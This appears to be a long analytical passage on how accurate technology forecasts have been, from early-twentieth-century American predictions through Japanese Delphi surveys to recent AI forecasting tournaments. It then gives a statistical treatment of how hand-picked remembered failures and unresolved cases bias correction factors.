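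### American forecasts for the twentieth century

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't improve it at all. Predictions of continuity were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Wise could score only written predictions, and counting those that had not yet fully come true as successes was generous.

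In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate all 100. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the judges used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had materialised.

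About 45% of the forecasts passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book suggests that they did not. They rated its 25 "less likely" innovations as even bets "give or take a factor of five", or roughly 17% to 83%, so they must have given each of the first 100 a chance of more than 83%.

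This is strong evidence that the two men were overconfident, but weaker evidence about which way forecasters usually err. Every entry on the list is something Kahn and Wiener expected to exist by 2000, so an entry can be wrong only by being too optimistic. The list leaves out inventions they failed to foresee, and an invention that arrived as early as 1970 counts simply as a success. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts about the same 100 innovations in 1967, so we can't tell which forecasts were difficult.

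Albright suggested that computing did well because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this idea on the prices of 53 technologies. They extended each price trend from a past date, using only earlier data, and measured the error. The errors grew with time in a regular way, so they could attach probabilities to new forecasts. They put the chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. By contrast, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The 53 technologies are also a selected group, because an invention that never went on sale has no price history.

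### Hundreds of dated forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter rule in their study of about 300 forecasts, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, which was done for the US Defense Department. A forecast succeeded only if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen in seven to 13 years. About 38 to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. Experts best predicted whether something would happen, while quantitative methods best predicted when.

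Mullins, one of the researchers, then did a larger study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). He collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and was able to check 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of the 435 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was highest for population forecasts (41%) and lowest for economic forecasts (18%). For technology forecasts, it was 37%.

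In this study, the success rate did not decline for longer-range forecasts. It was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The scoring rule is partly responsible, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast but nine years on a 30-year one. But the first study used the same rule, so the rule can't explain why the results differ. The difference may come from the documents, which Open Philanthropy picked partly for their analytical rigour.

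Both studies concluded that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early, which would contradict the usual complaint about experts. But Mullins could calculate an error in years for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis, because the event had to have happened. Most of the other 187 forecasts were of events that had not happened by 2018, so their dates can only have been too early. If the 236 split evenly and the other 187 were all too early, about 72% of the forecasts would have been too early. The analysis also left out 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years.

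Nearly all the expert forecasts in the study came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Of 58 forecasts, 19 described events that later happened, on average about six years sooner than the experts expected. Someone who looked only at those 19 would call the experts pessimists. The other 39 had no recorded date, in most cases because the event still hadn't happened after half a century.

The experts' success rate was 17%, the lowest of any method with a reasonable number of forecasts. Mullins estimated that random guessing would score 21%, yet concluded that all the methods beat guessing. He tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, which can't show that any method was better. The low score isn't good evidence against experts in general, because it comes from one report, and some of that report's forecasts were hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would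 have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the ground warfare of 2020, and extracted 81 forecasts from five sources, including a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists then judged the forecasts within their expertise. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had a tested system, was selling one or had fielded one experimentally. The judges could give partial credit.

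The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, the same divide that Albright found. The list improves on Kahn and Wiener's by including a few forecasts that something would not happen. One source said that aircraft would carry powerful lasers by 2020, and another said they would not, so at least one had to be wrong.

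Several choices probably affected the score. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain statement that the technology would exist. This penalized cautious forecasters too heavily when the technology never arrived and gave them too much credit when it did. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge. The study appeared two years before the deadline, which could only have lowered the score for technologies that were still on their way. Important technologies that all five sources had missed were not counted. Kott and Perconti considered this a profound limitation, since failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as much as expecting one that never works.

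### Japan's expert surveys

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Japanese government, which has polled experts about the next 30 years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The median year they give for each topic becomes the forecast. In 2009, expert panels reviewed the first five surveys and found that about 70% of the topics had come about at least in part (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

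The word "partly" accounts for most of that figure. 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from a Japanese research institute, has results from about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey published | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
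| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey. The experts may have become worse at forecasting, but the organisers also added more basic science topics over the years, and these may take longer. A topic in the last column was not necessarily a wrong forecast, because some experts had given dates more than 20 years ahead. In 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), assessors reviewed another 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found about 70% at least partly realised.

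A rating of "partly realised" could mean very little. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came about more than five years early, and the panels rated all 13 as only partly realised. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes. The experts had forecast it for 2017, and few people in 2009 would have agreed that it had arrived.

The panels did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because they often found it hard to say when something had happened. The surveys therefore provide no general forecast ratio, but some topics can be followed from one survey to the next. In 1977 the experts expected a way to stop cancers from spreading to be found by 1993, 16 years later. The next three surveys each put it 15 to 21 years ahead, and it had still not been found in 2009.

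In 1971 the experts forecast that scientists would clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Dolly the sheep's birth was announced in February 1997, so the forecast was good, with a ratio of about 0.9. But experts who answered the sixth survey just before the announcement did not expect cloned livestock until 2015. Yokoo thinks the method anticipates breakthroughs poorly, because a median hides the few people who foresee them.

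Results also differed by field in Japan. Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy had low shares. In the life sciences, the experts had expected 46 of the 1992 topics to be realised after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 of them were already at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two long-range topics were realised early.

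### Why the success rates range from 14% to 76%

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently:

| Study | Forecasts scored | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average rating is at least "Okay" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event comes within 30% of the predicted wait | 38 to 39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | The same | 35% |
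| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system exists anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Yokoo | 4,320 | Topic is at least partly realised by 2009 | About 70% |

An early event counts as a failure only in the studies with the lowest success rates. If an engineer in 1970 forecast a device for 2000 and it appeared in 1980, Fye and colleagues would count a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count a success. A looser test can also raise the score for the same forecasts. Kott and Perconti found that 81% of the forecasts they assessed were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. Someone could therefore cite a respectable figure either to praise forecasters or to condemn them.

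We therefore cannot use any of these rates to decide how much to adjust a new forecast. The comparisons within each study are more useful, because the same judges applied the same rule to every field. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and the Japanese panels all found that forecasts about information did better than forecasts about large physical systems. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

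### The 2022 tournament

Panels that answer set questions avoid some of these problems. The organisers write down each question and how it will be judged before anyone answers, and they count people who expect nothing to happen along with everyone else. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages, rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts, and ended on 31 October 2022.

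The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. For AI, the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
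| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely things happen, so a low probability for one event isn't necessarily a mistake. But if the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. In fact, all four depended on rapid progress in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so it is fairer to say that both groups missed one big development than that they made four separate mistakes.

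By contrast, superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000. The machines captured about 10,000.

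The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. That choice of questions favored the rules, and a tournament with more questions like the four on AI would have ranked at least the no-change rule differently. The 38 questions are also all short-term, and the next group resolves in 2030.

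### Other panels on AI

Forecasts in an earlier tournament showed no overall bias toward high or low values. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell within the range of values forecasters had thought possible. Overall, outcomes landed in the top tenth of the range about as often as in the bottom tenth, as they should if the forecasters were unbiased.

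Forecasters made two opposite errors, which the average hid. They expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that all of these were good measures of AI progress, since the questions on computing power mostly concerned supercomputers that run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

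The AI Digest, a website, later recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed the results:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (people's score is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
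| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents had volunteered, and they were unusually bullish. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, their forecasts for the tests were mostly close or too low, and they expected only about half the revenue the companies achieved. A group like this should have overestimated progress if AI was generally overhyped. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which quoted an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculated that with the correct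 figure, and growth at the top of the range many respondents assumed, they would have forecast about $19 billion, still far too low.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer panel that aims to include a wider range of views, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month to track how their opinions change. A survey that opened on 20 April 2026 asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI completes 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the measure stood at 1.5 hours and that the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, about 90% of the year-end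 forecast.

The panel also raised its ratings of AI's importance by 2040 when the institute repeated the question. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Assuming that AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert still expected this to take until 2050, and the median superforecaster until 2047. Those forecasts are censored, so we can't yet tell whether they are too late, even though the panel has recently underestimated AI test scores.

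### The 2024 survey and Todd's comparison

In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem was about 2054. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Todd had already reported that AI seemed to have solved another prize problem that September, although formal validation could take several years. If the Riemann proof counts as AI's work, the survey overestimated the wait by a factor of about 15. Simon's famous forecast about chess underestimated the wait by a factor of 4.

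The survey is better evidence than Simon's forecast because it reports the middle forecast of a large group that included sceptics. But this result comes from only one question, which nobody would have singled out if AI had made no such progress. Treating that question as typical of the whole survey repeats the mistake of quoting only Simon.

In October 2026, Todd compared the survey with several other forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison includes his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected, but it had reached 94% by September. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the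 end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the conclusion suits an argument he had already made. In March 2025 he had written that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His article also appeared in October, when a forecast for the end of 2026 could already count as too slow but not yet as too fast. Lehmann found the same bias in his simulation. For example, superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high, but he couldn't yet score it.

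Still, underestimates were easy to find. The tournament and the monthly panel both fixed their questions in advance, and forecasters in both tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests of ability. He also reports a mixed result for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that time, yet events as a whole had moved only 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

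### When forecasters expect too much and when too little

The direction of error depends on the field. Energy forecasts have mostly been too optimistic, including those for the cost of nuclear power, the price of hydrogen and the long-range energy topics in Japan's surveys. Computing forecasts have been more accurate, and their errors in recent years have more often been in expecting progress too late. A likely reason is that engineers can copy a better program at once, while a better power plant still has to be financed and built. This doesn't explain why so many advances in the life sciences, which require long experiments, came earlier than forecast in Japan's surveys, although the panels judged partial success leniently, which may account for some of them.

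The direction of the error also depends on the period, even within one field. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, more than half gave dates for human-level AI that proved too early. In the 2024 survey, the date AI researchers gave for a mathematical breakthrough proved far too late. The questions differed, but both surveys covered ordinary members of the profession instead of relying on famous ones. A reader who knew only one survey would correct the other's forecasts in the wrong direction.

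Todd attributes the recent errors to uncertainty about a change in trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early the next year nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is a sensible response to uncertainty, but they were too low because the new trend continued. If it had ended, the same method would have given forecasts that were too high.

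Forecasters have had more trouble predicting the effects of AI than its test scores, much as Wise found for older technologies. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern and greatly underestimated revenue. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little change so far in output or employment across the economy.

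## How biased anecdotes distort a correction factor

Complete lists and fixed panels include the forecasts that came true, but most people who want to correct a new forecast have only the remembered failures, so they average those. In a simple model, the resulting correction factor can be close to 3 even when the forecasters had no bias, and collecting more anecdotes doesn't help.

### A model of remembered failures

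Forecast ratios are awkward to average. If one event takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long, the errors are equal and opposite, but the ordinary average of the ratios 2 and 0.5 is 1.25 rather than 1. Averaging their logarithms solves this. The natural logarithm (ln) of 2 is 0.69 and that of 0.5 is −0.69, so the average is 0, which converts back to a ratio of 1 because ln(1) is 0.

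Let *R* be the natural logarithm of the forecast ratio, and suppose that *R* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The model needs a few more symbols:

- μ is the mean of *R* over all forecasts, remembered or not. The true correction factor is e^μ, so forecasters with no overall bias have a μ of 0 and a factor of 1.
- σ is the standard deviation of *R*, which measures how much the errors vary. If σ is ln 2, about two-thirds of the ratios are within a factor of two of the typical one.
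- *c* is the threshold for being remembered. People remember a forecast only if its *R* is greater than *c*.
- *a* is (*c* − μ)/σ, the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations.
- φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ(*a*) is the area under the curve to the left of *a*. The share of forecasts that people remember is therefore 1 − Φ(*a*).

The mean of *R* among the remembered forecasts is then

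μ + σφ(*a*)/(1 − Φ(*a*)).

The formula follows from writing *R* as μ + σ*Z*, where *Z* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People remember the forecasts with *Z* above *a*. The average *Z* of those forecasts is the integral of *z*φ(*z*) from *a* upwards, divided by their share, 1 − Φ(*a*). The slope of the bell curve at *z* is −*z*φ(*z*), so the integral is φ(*a*). Multiplying the average *Z* by σ and adding μ gives the formula.

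The second term is always positive, so the remembered mean is always higher than the true mean. The remembered mean must also be higher than *c*, whatever the forecasters were like.

### Good and bad forecasters leave similar anecdotes

Suppose σ is ln 2, or 0.693, and people remember only events that took at least twice as long as forecast, so *c* is also ln 2. If the forecasters are unbiased, μ is 0 and *a* is 1. The height of the curve at *a* is 0.242, and 15.9% of forecasts lie beyond that point. Dividing 0.242 by 0.159 gives 1.525, and multiplying by σ gives 1.057. Exponentiating gives a ratio of about 2.9.

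If events typically take one and a half times as long as forecast, μ is 0.405 and *a* is 0.415. The height of the curve at *a* is 0.366, the share beyond *a* is 33.9%, and the remembered mean is 0.405 + 0.748, or 1.154. The anecdotal factor is therefore about 3.2.

The table adds three other groups of forecasters under the same filter:

| True correction factor | Factor calculated from the anecdotes | Share of all forecasts late by a factor of two or more |
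|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 34% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 72% |

The forecasters in the first row are pessimists, and the events they predict typically arrive in half the time they forecast. But anyone who learned about them from anecdotes would multiply their next forecast by 2.6 instead of halving it. The forecasters in the second row are unbiased, but anyone relying on anecdotes would change their forecast of 20 years to 58.

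The last column separates the groups much better. Out of 100 forecasts, about 16 would fail badly if the forecasters were unbiased and about 34 if the true factor were 1.5, a difference that chance would rarely hide. But a list of anecdotes can't supply this failure rate, because it omits the total number of forecasts.

A 34% share of bad failures could also come from unbiased forecasters whose errors vary much more, with a σ of about ln 5.3. To distinguish them from biased forecasters with less variable errors, a researcher would also have to count the events that came surprisingly early. Among the unbiased forecasters, another 34% of events would arrive in half the forecast time or less, compared with fewer than 6% if the true factor were 1.5 and σ were ln 2.

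The anecdotes also look more consistent than the forecasts they came from. In the unbiased case, the spread of the ratios shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.4, because the filter removes everything on one side. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correction factor would typically run from about 2.3 to 3.6 with ten anecdotes and from about 2.7 to 3.1 with 100, so collecting more anecdotes would increase confidence in a number that is almost three times too high.

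Working backwards from the anecdotes to the true factor requires knowing σ and *c*, and nobody knows either for the forecasts people retell. Even if both were known, ten anecdotes would be too few for a precise answer. An anecdotal factor of 2.9 would mean a true factor of 1, and 3.2 would mean 1.5, but the interval of 2.3 to 3.6 from ten anecdotes is compatible with true factors from below 0.5 to a little above 2.

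The bell curve is an assumption, and the anecdotes contain even less information under some other curves. Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty used a Pareto distribution, in which very large values are more common. If forecast ratios followed this distribution, the chance that a ratio exceeds *x* would be (*k*/*x*)^α, where *k* is larger for more optimistic forecasters. Among the ratios above 2, the chance of exceeding *x* would be (2/*x*)^α, which doesn't depend on *k*. The anecdotal factor would be 2e^(1/α), or about 5.4 if α is 1. It would be the same for every group of forecasters with a *k* of 2 or less, so nobody could learn anything about their bias from it.

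### Other filters

The anecdotal correction factor depends at least as much on how late an event must be for people to remember it as on the forecasters' bias. For unbiased forecasters, the factor would be 1.7 if people remembered every late event, but 4.0 if they remembered only events that took at least three times as long as forecast. A writer who chooses more striking examples can therefore raise the factor more than a real doubling of the forecasters' bias would.

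A sharp threshold is also unrealistic, since people remember some small misses and forget some large ones. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives a more general formula for a similar problem, in which journals publish some research results and not others. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a result of size *x* gets published, then the frequency of *x* in the published record is its frequency among all results, multiplied by *p*(*x*) and divided by the average value of *p*. The sharp threshold is the special case in which *p* is 0 below *c* and 1 above it.

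By one estimate, statistically significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. Nobody has a similar figure for forecasts. If we assume that people are also 30 times more likely to remember an event that took at least twice as long as forecast, anecdotes give a correction factor of 2.4 for unbiased forecasters and 3.0 for forecasters whose true factor is 1.5. If people are only 10 times more likely to remember such an event, the factors are 1.9 and 2.6. A few remembered successes therefore make the anecdotes more informative, but the factor is still much too high.

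Some collections, such as Quartz's list of famous failures, keep large misses in both directions. Suppose people remember only events that took at least twice as long as forecast or at most half as long. If forecasters are unbiased, the two kinds of miss balance, and the average ratio of actual to forecast time is still 1, as it should be. But the spread grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3 because the nearly accurate forecasts are missing. Readers of such a list would conclude that forecasts are almost worthless, even though two-thirds of all forecasts were right to within a factor of two.

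The average is correct only because the forecasters were unbiased. If the true correction factor is 1.5, late events pass the filter about six times as often as early ones, and the average of the remembered ratios is 2.3. Collecting both kinds of failure is better than collecting only one, but it still exaggerates any bias in the forecasts.

### Leaving out unfinished cases

People who calculate a correction factor often make a second mistake, which has the opposite effect. They use only resolved forecasts, which leaves out events that haven't happened yet, and those are likely to be the slow ones.

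Suppose five people each forecast that a different event would take 20 years. Three of the events happened, after 20, 30 and 40 years, so their ratios of actual to forecast time are 1, 1.5 and 2, with a median of 1.5. The other two still haven't happened after 60 years, so their ratios are at least 3. Leaving them out makes the forecasters look better than they were.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that treating these patients' time so far as their final figure underestimates the true survival time. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, which uses each case for as long as researchers know the event has not happened. Each time an event occurs, the researcher calculates the share of cases open just before it that remained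 open afterwards, then multiplies these shares together.

For the five forecasts, the calculation has three steps:

| Years after the forecast | Cases open just before | Events | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The median is the time at which the share still open falls to half or below. Here it is 40 years, which gives a forecast ratio of 2 instead of 1.5. An average isn't useful here because it depends on when the last two events happen, if they ever do.

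In this example, anyone could find the median by lining up the five cases and taking the middle one. The method is more useful when people made the forecasts at different times. Suppose one of the two unfinished forecasts is only 25 years old. It counts as open at 20 years but drops out of the calculation by 30, leaving three cases. The share still open then falls from 80% to 53% at 30 years and to 27% at 40. It first falls below half at 40 years, so the median ratio is still 2. Treating the 25 years as final would give 1.5.

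D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, give an invented example of ten hospital patients, five of whom die of heart and circulatory disease during a year. The median time to death among those five is 180 days, while the Kaplan–Meier median for all ten is 250 days.

Forecasts often break the method's conditions. The first is that a case must not drop out for a reason connected with its prospects. This condition fails when patients leave a drug trial because they are getting worse, or when a company abandons a product because it doesn't work. If a researcher records the product as merely unfinished on the day the company gave up, the estimated ratio will be too low.

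D'Arrigo and colleagues also require that cases have the same chances whether they joined the study early or late, and that the researcher knows the date of each event. Forecasts about AI from the 1960s and the 2020s may well differ in their chances, and the panels that checked Japan's expert surveys often couldn't say when something had happened. The calculation also assumes independent events, so several forecasts of the first fusion power plant can't count as several cases.

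Mixing short and long forecasts can also bias the estimate. By the end of 2026, an unfinished 50-year forecast from 1990 has a ratio of at least 0.7, while an unfinished five-year forecast from the same year has a ratio of at least 7. The long forecasts therefore drop out of the calculation at low ratios, and mostly short ones determine the rest of the curve. If short forecasts tend to have high ratios, as Papert's summer plan did, the estimate will be too high. Researchers can reduce this bias by analysing short and long forecasts separately.

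Finally, the method can't give a median until about half the events have happened. If three of the five events still hadn't happened after 60 years, a researcher could say only that the median ratio was more than 3. That lower bound would still be better than the median of the two events that had happened.

Remembering only very late events raises the correction factor, and leaving out unfinished ones lowers it, but the two errors don't reliably cancel. If someone looks back at a large set of 20-year forecasts after 60 years and counts only finished events that took at least twice as long as forecast, every ratio of actual to forecast time will lie between 2 and 3. With σ at ln 2, the anecdotal factor is 2.4 for unbiased forecasters and 2.5 for forecasters whose true factor is 3. The first figure is far too high and the second is too low, and both mostly reflect the limits of 2 and 3.

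### Reweighting the remembered forecasts

A researcher who knows how likely each kind of forecast is to be remembered can correct for the bias by weighting each remembered forecast by 1 divided by that probability. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* (Zhang, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes this correction for medical data. If people with certain characteristics have a 25% chance of entering the data, each one who does enter stands for four people in the population and should get a weight of 4.

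Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 forecasts came true on time and the other 20 have a ratio of 3, and that people remember 10% of the accurate forecasts and 80% of the late ones. The remembered record then contains 8 accurate forecasts and 16 late ones, and averaging their logarithms gives a factor of 2.1. Multiplying the 8 by 10 and the 16 by 1.25 restores the original 80 and 20, and the factor falls to the correct value of 1.2.

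The researcher needs only the relative probabilities. If people remembered 1% of the accurate forecasts and 8% of the late ones, the remembered record would be smaller but have the same proportions, so the same correction would work. But the ratio has to be right. If the researcher thought people remembered 20% of the accurate forecasts instead of 10%, the corrected factor would be 1.4.

Weighting can't correct for kinds of forecast that have no chance of being remembered. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), a paper on samples that people choose to join, assumes that everyone in the population has a positive probability of inclusion. A catalogue that accepts only failures violates this assumption, and a researcher can't give extra weight to successes it leaves out. The only remaining option is to assume a shape for the missing part of the distribution, such as a bell curve, and the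 Pareto example shows how much the correction then depends on that choice.

The probability that a given forecast will be retold is usually unknown. According to *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the main difficulty with any sample not drawn at random is not knowing who chooses to take part. Most methods get round this by assuming that the choice depends only on things the researcher can see, such as age, and not on the answer itself. That assumption fails in the paper's example of a Spanish survey about mood during the pandemic, where people in a good mood seem to have been more willing to answer.

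Remembered forecasts are an extreme case of this kind, because people remember them for the error that the researcher wants to measure. Liu and colleagues offer a method for such cases, but it needs a second sample, drawn at random from the same population. It also works best with a variable that is related to the answer but has no effect of its own on who takes part. Nobody has a random sample of forecasts for most of the history of science. A suitable variable is also hard to find, since most things that might affect a forecast's accuracy, such as its boldness or its author's fame, also affect whether people repeat it.

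Andrews and Kasy found a way to estimate publication probabilities for experiments by comparing published studies with other researchers' replications, which used the same methods. Without selective publication, the original result should be larger than the replication about as often as it is smaller. If the originals are usually larger, the size of the imbalance shows how strongly journals preferred large results.

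Nobody can repeat Simon's 1957 forecast in this way. The closest substitute would be another of his forecasts, such as the 1994 one about chess, which came true on time. But Andrews and Kasy warn that their method may fail if people publish repeats only when they debunk the original. Someone who searched a famous forecaster's papers for a success to set against a failure would create the same problem.

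Borrowing the probabilities from another subject would also be risky. In research on the minimum wage, Andrews and Kasy estimated that studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times more likely to be published than studies finding no significant effect, a much weaker preference than the one in psychology. In a set of studies on deworming children, results that were not significant seemed more likely to be published, although that estimate was very uncertain.

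### Do people allow for selection on their own?

Hand-picked examples would matter little if readers discounted them. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do. Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, bet on which of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a dropout, had started a company worth over $1 billion. They would earn a $1 bonus for choosing correctly.

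Before betting, some participants saw five successful companies, each with a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same companies, each with a different founder who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples. Lifchits and colleagues told the first two groups that there were plenty of counterexamples, and checked that participants understood how the examples had been chosen. Participants also had to confirm that the two founders in the bet would come from a representative database that excluded the companies they had seen. The analysis covered the 1,317 of 1,650 people who passed these checks.

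| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 87% | 85% |
| None | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 32% | 78% |

The examples had been picked to fit a story, so they held no useful information about the bet, and the three groups should have bet alike. Instead, the choice of examples moved the bets by 55 percentage points. Many participants also gave reasons of their own, such as that graduates are persistent or that dropouts are creative, and these usually matched the examples they had seen.

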